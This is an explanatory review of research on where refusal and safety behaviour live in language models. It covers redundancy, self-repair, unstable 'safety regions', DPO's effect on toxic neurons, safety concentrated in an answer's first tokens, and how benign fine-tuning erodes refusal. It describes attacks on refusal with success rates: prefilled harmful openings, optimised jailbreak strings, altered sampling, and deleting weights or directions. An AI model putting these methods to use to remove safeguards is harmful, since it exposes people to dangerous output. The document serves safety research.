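Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring corners are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. A feature active at strength 1 therefore makes its two neighbours look active at 0.31 and the other two features at −0.81. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the −0.81, and subtracting a small constant first also removes the 0.31.

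Suppose the two numbers are the outputs of two neurons, and the pentagon's corner at (1, 0) stands for weapons and the next corner, at (0.31, 0.95), for fraud. A search that uses weapons prompts will correctly rank the first neuron higher, and a search that uses fraud prompts will correctly rank the second higher. Deleting the first neuron would remove the weapons feature but also distort the other four.

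Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which results from these toy models generalise to real networks. Language models may also be tidier than the argument implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. This weakens the case for giving up on neurons, although a sparse description can still include neurons that have several functions.

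### A mechanism that the score misses

Redundancy can hide a mechanism even when every unit has only one function. Suppose two units in a model each add 1 to a sum $s$, and the model refuses with probability

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma\bigl(10(s-0.8)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A first-order score such as SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a unit by multiplying the unit's contribution, here 1, by the slope of the probability at the current $s$, which is $10\,P(1-P)$.

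| Units working | $s$ | Probability of refusal | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.999994 | 0.00006 |
| One | 1 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

With both units working, each one scores about 0.00006, because the curve is almost flat when refusal is nearly certain. Using the loss, $-\log P$, instead gives the same figure. Deleting one unit lowers the probability by 0.12, about 2,000 times the estimate, and deleting both almost eliminates refusal. A search with any reasonable cut-off would therefore discard both units, even though they are the entire mechanism.

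Deleting the units one at a time and measuring the result is better, but can still mislead. Deleting either unit alone lowers the refusal rate by 12 percentage points, so adding the two effects would predict a 76% refusal rate with both deleted. The actual rate is 0.03%. If these units produced the hospital's unwanted refusal and the developer removed only one of them, the model would still refuse the nurses 88% of the time.

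The same example shows how two searches can find completely different units in the same mechanism. Suppose the first unit adds 1.1 and the second adds 0.9 on weapons prompts, and the reverse on fraud prompts. A search that keeps only the top-ranked unit will return the first unit for weapons and the second for fraud, although both units feed the same sum and the model applies the same rule to it.

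This problem is milder in real searches because models are more certain about some prompts than others. Including prompts near the threshold, where the slope is steep, raises the average scores of the units involved. Deleting the highest-scoring weights in the 2024 experiments stopped Llama 2 from refusing, so first-order scores find some of the weights that refusal depends on. The example mainly shows that a low score is poor evidence that a unit is unimportant.

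### Self-repair

In the two-unit model, both units are always active. A spare unit might instead stay inactive until the main one fails, so its own first-order score would be exactly zero. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports behaviour close to this in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers.

The researchers used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top choice for the next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement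 also deprives later layers of their normal input.

This happened because later layers compensated. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. In their main example, layer 20 made up for part of the loss of layer 18. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less after the knockout. In the middle layers, where compensation was greatest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

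None of this required retraining. The later layers kept the same weights and reacted to a changed residual stream. An earlier study of GPT-2 Small found "backup heads" that behaved similarly, and suggested dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, as a possible cause. The model in the 2023 study was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

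The experiment concerned facts and whole layers, so its 70% figure does not carry over to refusal. Refusal may have backup components, such as the hydra features that Joad and colleagues mention. If so, a search on the intact model would tend to find only the components in normal use, and a developer who edited those might see the old behaviour return through the backups.

### More than one correct explanation

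Even a search that tested every subset of a network might find more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran such a search on networks small enough to allow it. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran every circuit, meaning every connected subset of neurons and links, on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 such assignments per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

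As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in the study had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model learns a vast number of tasks, so it might have fewer explanations per task than these small networks suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size needs to show it. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

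The number of circuits found depends on how a circuit is defined. The researchers required a circuit to be sufficient on its own, and redundancy makes many different subsets sufficient. In the two-unit model, either unit alone produces refusal 88% of the time, so a lenient test would accept the first unit, the second, or both together. A developer can preserve refusal by keeping any of these three, but removing it requires disabling every sufficient subset, so the search has to continue after finding the first one.

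Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that predicts and controls behaviour may be good enough for practical purposes, even if other explanations work equally well.

"Refusing harmful requests" may cover several different processes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different variants of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. It proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit in each group. Searches for safety regions usually group prompts by topic or pool them all instead.

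### Four methods and ten data sets

Li and colleagues tested how consistently four published methods find the same safety regions when the prompts change. The method of Wei and colleagues ranks weights and has two versions, SNIP and Wanda. SafeNeuron, by Zhao and colleagues, searches for rows and columns, while SafeLayer searches for a run of whole layers. NLSR trains a LoRA correction that makes a model safer, reduces the correction's rank, and selects the largest 20% of the remaining entries.

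For each method they assembled ten sets of harmful prompts: the one from the original paper and nine new samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers about many kinds of harm. They ran the search once per set and computed the overlap of the ten resulting regions $S_0$ to $S_9$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

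The overlap is the number of parameters in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. The researchers then removed from every region the parameters that the same method ranked highly on ordinary instructions, and recalculated the overlap.

| Method | Models | Overlap | Overlap without utility parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
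| Wanda | The same four | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| NLSR | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B, Phi-3 mini | No unique region | No unique region |

The SNIP result for the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B, an overlap of 0.29 across ten regions, is far above chance. Two random sets that each hold 1% of the weights would share 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and together cover 1.99%, so their overlap would be about 0.005. Ten random sets would almost certainly have no weight common to all of them, even among 6.7 billion. Adding more sets can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, so any two of the ten real regions must overlap by at least 0.29, nearly 60 times the chance level for a pair. The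 searches are clearly detecting something stable in the model, but the overlap is still far below the 1 that convergent identifiability would require.

Some of the stability has little to do with safety. A Wanda score depends partly on the size of the weight, which is the same for every data set. Large weights will tend to appear on every list, even one made from data unrelated to safety, such as recipes. This may be why Wanda's regions agree so much better than SNIP's.

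The results after subtraction support the same conclusion. Among the top 1% of weights by SNIP score in Llama 2 7B, removing the top 2% of utility weights lowered the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. So a weight on all ten lists was only about 62% as likely to survive as the average weight on at least one. The weights shared by all the searches thus disproportionately serve general abilities, and the results overlap less on the weights that might be specific to safety.

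The measure is strict. If three regions consist of the weights {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, the first two overlap by 0.5, as do the last two, but all three overlap by only 0.2. Any method that ranks weights from 128 prompts will also place some weights just above the cut-off in one sample and just below it in the next, so an overlap of exactly 1 would be unlikely even if a well-defined region existed.

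Sampling noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement between searches. Li and colleagues ran SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, subtracted utility neurons, and measured how the overlap changed as they added data sets one at a time. The overlap fell by only 3.3% when the last set added was one of the nine from PKU-SafeRLHF, but by 23.7% when it was the original paper's set. Judging by their text embeddings (numerical summaries of what a text is about), the nine sets are almost identical in meaning, while the original is slightly different. A developer who checked a region only with fresh samples from one source would therefore overestimate its stability.

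The researchers also built sets of prompts that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or human trafficking. For the SNIP and Wanda methods, sets closer in meaning gave regions that overlapped more, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. But five kinds of harm give only ten pairs of sets to compare, and several of the SNIP correlations could be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, with 12 kinds of harm, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. SafeNeuron seems to depend less on subject matter, but its regions still differ for reasons that the meaning of the prompts does not explain.

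SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first held up. The first stage compares the activations of pairs of ordinary questions with those of pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. The two kinds of pair look alike in the first layers, diverge in the middle ones, and then stay apart. Li and colleagues saw this pattern with all ten sets of harmful questions. The second stage multiplies the parameters in a candidate run of layers by a constant, then counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refuses. The run should end where this count is highest, or lowest if the constant is less than 1.

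Here they could not reproduce the published counts. The original code for detecting refusals was unavailable, so they used phrase lists and a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human rater. With three sets of questions, the curves peaked at different layers. The peaks for Llama 2 were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, which does not fit a single block of consecutive safety layers. The layers where a model begins to distinguish harmful from harmless questions appear to be stable, while the layers where scaling most affects refusal depend on the questions.

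Li and colleagues say their findings assess how consistent the methods are and do not refute the practical results others obtained with them. That caution is justified, since they compared lists and did not test what happens when the regions are deleted or frozen. They also did not repeat the comparison with ten sets of ordinary instructions, so we can't tell whether safety regions are unusually unstable or whether these methods would give equally unstable regions for arithmetic or French.

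### Comparing directions instead of lists

Lists of weights may be the wrong thing to compare, because two searches can choose entirely different weights and still affect the same direction in the residual stream. This can happen because weights in the same row of a matrix take different inputs but contribute to the same output. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, therefore looked for a set of directions in weight space specific to safety, using five Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

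They start with the alignment update, the difference between a developer's finished model and the base model it was made from. The top $k$ directions in a singular value decomposition of each matrix in this update form the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tune the finished model in two ways, on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful exchanges, and keep only the part of each new update $\Delta$ that lies in the subspace:

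$$\tilde\Delta = U_k U_k^{\top}\Delta$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should hold a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematical one.

The share of each update that lay in the subspace grew in proportion to $k$. It was about the same for both updates, and about the same as in random subspaces. But keeping only the top alignment directions preserved more of what the model had learned than keeping the same number of random ones, whether it had learned mathematics or harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, and that the directions amplify both kinds of learning equally.

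Their own figures are less even than that. These are the results for Llama 2 7B when they kept half the directions, with harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version of the model | Accuracy in mathematics | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Top alignment directions kept | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Random directions kept | 0.25 | 2.09–2.15 |
| Whole update kept | 0.30 | 3.41 |

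The alignment directions preserved 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for random directions, and 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with less than 25% for random directions. The two smaller Qwen models show a similar imbalance, but Qwen2.5 7B and the smallest Llama do not. The alignment directions may therefore matter somewhat more for harm than for mathematics in some models. However, the two scales are hard to compare and the accuracies are rounded, so the results do not prove that a safety subspace exists.

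In a second test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful exchanges, then removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical ability declined together, whereas a developer would want to remove only the harmfulness. Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions, and it reduced mathematical ability more.

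Perhaps a safety subspace exists but lies somewhere other than in the top alignment directions. To check, the researchers compared the main directions of different updates with one another. For each pair of updates they took just enough top directions to account for a chosen share of each update's total size, and computed

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top} Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

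where $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions, and the top line adds up the squared cosines between all pairs of directions, one from each set. The result is 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the larger and 0 if the two are at right angles. For single directions it is just the squared cosine, so (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.36. Two random sets of 410 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.1.

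Alignment training makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so if both acted on a safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any of the five models. The result was the same for a small Llama model that the researchers had made safe with direct preference optimisation.

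The training setup may explain at least part of this. The researchers produced the mathematical and harmful updates by training the same finished model with the same settings. The alignment update started from the base model and came from the developer's far longer training, which also taught the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Two short training runs that start from the same model might well share directions regardless of what they teach.

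Ponkshe and colleagues partly address this by making their own safety update, training base models only on safe answers from a public data set. In the resulting models, the largest overlap was between the safety update and the mathematical one, which a common starting point can't explain. However, this training did not make the models very safe. Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own chat version scored 1.74. An update that improves safety so little may mostly teach the model to answer questions, and learning to answer mathematics questions could plausibly move the weights in similar directions.

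The study has other limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested only linear subspaces, so they could have missed a mechanism that depends on combinations of directions. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters. The weight experiments included only one useful skill, mathematics, so they cannot show how safety overlaps with others, such as medical advice or translation. The study is good evidence against the popular idea that safety sits in the main directions of an alignment update, where a developer can protect or filter it separately. It is weaker evidence that no separable part exists.

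### How the results fit together

Differences in what was measured explain much of the apparent conflict between these negative results and the experiments in which deleting a few weights or removing one direction ended refusal.

A refusal direction can exist in a space that harmful and harmless prompts share completely. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that harmful prompts overlapped with mathematics prompts about as much as with other harmful prompts. But this overlap depends only on which dimensions the activations use, not on where they lie within those dimensions. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), and two harmless ones have (−4, 0) and (0, −4). Both pairs span the same plane, so the overlap is 1. The difference between their averages is (4, 4), a direction in that plane that separates the prompts perfectly, since adding the two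 numbers gives 4 for each harmful prompt and −4 for each harmless one.

Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar point, though they did not test it experimentally. They accept that a direction can control refusal in a given model, but deny that it amounts to a stable subspace reserved for safety. Their study and the 2024 work on refusal directions both include Llama 2 7B, so the two findings coexist in one model family, but neither group measured how much of the refusal direction lies inside the shared subspace.

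Another possibility is that different weights do the same job. Exhaustive searches on XOR networks show this for toy models, but the evidence in language models is indirect. Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmful output by deleting either the top-ranked weights or the next group, and the weights that Qi and colleagues found with one set of harmful prompts also mattered for refusing others. A region can therefore matter beyond the prompts used to find it, even if a search with other prompts would have picked out different weights. None of these studies tested directly whether different regions do the same job in refusal, by deleting the ten regions that Li and colleagues found one at a time and testing every damaged model on the same prompts.

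Such an experiment could also help decide between three explanations that Li and colleagues suggest for the poor overlap but did not test. If the safety region has a fuzzy boundary, deleting only the weights common to all ten lists should cause most of the loss of refusal. If other neurons take over when part of the region is disabled, deleting any one region should leave much of refusal intact, and deleting all ten together should remove far more. If safety is distributed and varies with the input, deleting a region found from fraud prompts should affect refusals about fraud more than refusals about weapons.

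In existing deletion experiments, removing a single region often ended most refusals, which suggests that other regions do little to compensate, unless lenient judges exaggerated the effect. The effect also extended to new prompts, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for every topic. However, safety neurons found in different languages were mostly different, and the clearest disagreement between data sets appeared when the source of the data changed. A core with unclear boundaries and some parts that depend on the input would fit all these results, but so would other explanations.

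Finally, some of the positive results concern writing harmful answers rather than refusing. Orgad and colleagues deleted far fewer weights to cut harmful output than the 2024 experiments deleted to end refusal. The ability to write harmful answers may therefore be more compact than the ability to refuse. If so, failing to find a stable region for refusal would not be evidence against a stable region for harmful answers. However, the two studies used different scores and models, and the refusal weights were the more concentrated by depth. The closest thing to a convergence test for harmful answers is the overlap that Orgad and colleagues found between the weights for different harms. A direct comparison would need the same score, the same model and several data sets for each behaviour.

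## What safety training and later fine-tuning change

Researchers looking for safety weights in a finished model have to guess which weights matter. If they also have the model from before safety training, they can subtract one set of weights from the other and see exactly what changed. They can also check whether training removed the capacity for harmful output or left it in place but stopped the model from using it. If the capacity is still there, later training could make it usable again without teaching the model anything harmful.

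### Bypassing toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied abusive language in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and identified the MLP neurons that write most strongly in the probe's direction. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of continuations, one harmless and one toxic. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

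Training hardly changed the toxic neurons. Across the whole model, the weights before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99. Training did change the input to these neurons. A neuron adds $\sigma(k \cdot x)\,v$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is the stream, $k$ is the direction the neuron responds to, $v$ is the vector it writes, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns negative numbers into roughly zero. For example, if $k = (1,-1)$ and $x = (3,1)$, the product is 2 and the neuron writes its toxic vector. If training elsewhere shifts the stream by $(-1.5, 1)$, to $(1.5, 2)$, the product is −0.5 and the neuron writes almost nothing, even though $k$ and $v$ are the same. In GPT-2, the shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers.

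When the researchers scaled up $k$ in seven of the toxic neurons, toxicity returned to 0.458 and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This shows that the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, but it is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by making these neurons less active. Multiplying $k$ by a positive number can't change the sign of $k \cdot x$, ignoring a constant term that the formula leaves out, so the intervention mostly amplified the responses that remained.

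Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation more directly on four models. They took each model before DPO and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to the average activations those neurons have after DPO. They then did the same for every MLP neuron whose change under DPO had reduced toxicity, which was about half of all MLP neurons.

| Model | Toxicity before | 256 toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched | After DPO |
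|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in Gemma. Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Half of the neurons shifted in ways that made the output more toxic, which is probably why copying only the helpful half of the shifts reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models. The weights again barely changed, which supports the idea that training bypasses the capacity for toxic output, but the bypass is spread across far too many neurons to be treated as a switch.

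### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

Toxic language in a model that merely continues text is some way from refusal. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, came closer with an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the material to perform it on. Neither part is unsafe alone, just as "design" and "bomb" are each harmless in most sentences. They trained small transformers to follow the instructions, then to output a special token in place of an answer when the combination was unsafe. Training turns an MLP matrix $W$ into $W + \Delta W$, so for any input $x$ the new output is

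$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

The added term was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that $W$ itself could not produce. This is partly expected, because $W$ has more outputs than inputs, so even a random change would point mostly in such directions. But the change from ordinary instruction training did so much less, so the pattern seems specific to safety training.

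Safety training changes a model's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$. Jain and colleagues found that $\Delta W$ moved the activations of unsafe inputs into a separate cluster, stretched along one dominant direction. When they amplified this change by using $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$ with $\alpha$ above 1, a model with supervised safety training resisted jailbreaks better and still performed well on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced activations so similar to those of safe inputs that $\Delta W$ had little effect on them.

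The evidence that safety training adds something to the model is clearest in the artificial setting. The researchers found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they did so by comparing base models with chat models, which differ in much more than safety training. Zhao, Huang and colleagues later found that not all jailbreaks work by making a request look safe throughout the model. Training may also do more than add something, since results from the OLMo-3 checkpoints suggest that it can make the weights behind harmful answers easier to separate.

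### Safety in the first few words

If safety training adds something to a model, the addition could act throughout an answer or only at its start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this by taking 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and comparing how a chat model and its base model predict each successive token of the answer. At position $k$ they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence

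$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point, and $\pi$ is a model's distribution over the next token. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

By itself, this might only reflect the fact that chat training changes how all answers begin, but two experiments make the case stronger. In the first, the researchers began the answers of base models, which have no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. Training on internet text already makes a refusal likely after such an opening, so safety training can achieve most of its purpose by making the opening likely. In the second, they gave the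 chat version of Llama 2 the opening of a harmful answer. It continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases after five tokens and in only 57.0% after 40. The model still avoided a harmful continuation in 43% of cases after 40 harmful tokens, so its safety was concentrated at the start of the answer but not confined to it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the concentration to the training data. People write example refusals that refuse from the start, rather than ones that give half a set of bomb-making instructions and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

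To remedy this, they wrote such examples artificially, each with a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned the finished Llama 2 chat model on 256 safety examples, and half of the time they left out the harmful opening. They mixed in ordinary instructions answered by the original model to preserve its other behaviour.

| Test | ASR, original model | ASR, with recovery examples |
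|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The safety gains were largest on the tests most like the new training data and smallest on the optimised strings, which still worked in nearly a fifth of cases.

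*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages has an effect further into the answer. Over the first 128 tokens of unsafe answers, its method suppressed the unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO did, and the gap persisted well past the opening. A model also seems to carry information about harm after it has begun to comply, even though it does not act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless answers more and more clearly as the answer goes on, and do so much better than the activations at the answer's own words.

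### Harmless data can weaken refusal

Companies routinely fine-tune finished models on their own data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public sets of everyday instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and tested them on 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Both models became less safe, but the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. The researchers suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with its safety training.

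How much fine-tuning weakens safety depends on the data and the model. In the later experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries and to 15.4% after training on database queries, but only to 3.3% after training on school mathematics. For a Gemma model trained on the same three data sets, the rate never exceeded 2.9%.

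The broadest survey so far is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless data sets and three random seeds. Most runs used LoRA on 1,600 examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. For the seven dense models trained with LoRA, of the 21 runs on each data set, compliance rose this much in all 21 on Alpaca, 18 on Dolly and 15 on a set of coding instructions. Training on mathematics or medical exam questions almost never had this effect, except that mathematics raised compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B gave a numbered plan after 200 steps on Alpaca but still refused after 200 steps on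 mathematics.

### What the model still recognises

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model no longer recognises a harmful request or recognises it and answers anyway. To separate the two cases, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model to tell harmful from harmless requests. They did this at the two positions that Zhao, Huang and colleagues had compared, the end of the request and just before the answer. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. For each version, they divided the distance between the two groups' average scores by the spread within the groups, then divided the result by the original model's figure. A value of 1 means that the probe separates the requests as well as it did on the original model.

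| Position | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the median separation between harmful and harmless requests was at least 0.97 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had not moved. The drift was greatest for requests the model went on to answer. Models whose compliance had risen more had less separation left (rank correlation −0.87).

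This is strong evidence against forgetting, at least in the sense that the distinction disappears from the model. But the probes were almost perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and differed in style. Where refusal had weakened, the median separation on requests from other sources fell to 0.84 at the end of the request and to 0.46 just before the answer. The study also doesn't establish what causes the loss of refusal. The probe just before the answer may largely measure how inclined the model is to refuse, which is what changed.

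### Why refusal gives way so easily

If a refusal depends on its opening words, then protecting those words during fine-tuning should protect the refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this with a modified training objective that multiplies the learning signal from token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

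where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model's probability for the token and $\pi_\theta$ is the current one. At the start of training the two are equal and the factor is 1. Suppose training has tripled a token's probability. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the factor drops to 0.2 and learning there nearly stops. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value for all tokens after the fifth, it is still about 0.95.

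With this objective, Llama 2's attack success rate after training on dialogue summaries was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were almost as good. Performance suffered more in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The objective left the rest of the answer nearly free to change, so most of the loss of safety in these runs must have come from changes to the first few tokens.

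*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training every weight of Llama 3.1 8B on just 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate still exceeded 50% when the training used only the examples that conflicted least with safety. The few harmless examples that conflict most, which an earlier theory identified as the cause, therefore make the damage worse but are not needed for it. Guo and colleagues propose that training leaves the model's knowledge of harm intact but disrupts a narrow route in the last layers that turns this knowledge into a refusal.

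Support for this comes from a measure of how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in each matrix. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose by a factor of 11 in the last layer's MLP, while a comparable measure for science questions rose by a factor of 1.2. But this sensitivity rises whenever a model becomes less certain. For a single token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own score is $1-p$, and the measure uses the square of this derivative. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the square grows by a factor of 2,500, wherever in the network the change began. The size of the rise is therefore hard to interpret, although lower certainty doesn't explain why the rise was confined to the last layers.

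Their causal test is also weak evidence about which layer caused the problem. They copied the residual stream just before the answer from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, and copying it at the last layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal. The next token depends almost entirely on that final state, so the copy would have worked whichever layer had caused the problem. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusal began to diverge from those with intact refusal at 30% to 69% of their depth, which suggests that the change starts well before the last layers.

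The other argument that the route is intact is that the damage is easy to repair. After training on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. In a version with extra safety training, starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The second result proves little, because the same method works on base models with no safety training. The damage in Llama also went beyond safety. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of nearly a third of its margin over guessing. Qwen2.5 7B is a better example of selective damage, because its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its knowledge score fell by less than five points.

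A mathematical account by Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explains how training could harm safety even if its first steps avoid every direction that matters to it. Suppose safety is sensitive to movement along one direction, so that moving a distance $d$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2$. Training starts with no speed along that direction, but the curvature of its own objective bends the path towards it with acceleration $\gamma$. After time $t$ the model has moved $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$, and the cost is

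$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so a developer who checked only that the first update looked harmless would miss the problem. The result holds only early in training and under idealised conditions, including that the original model is already optimal. In the runs where Cao and colleagues saw refusal weaken, compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the steps. Fourth-power growth would have produced almost none of the rise by then. The theorem concerns a different quantity from compliance, so these runs don't refute it, but they suggest that the first steps of ordinary fine-tuning don't avoid the sensitive directions as the theory assumes.

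### Emergent misalignment

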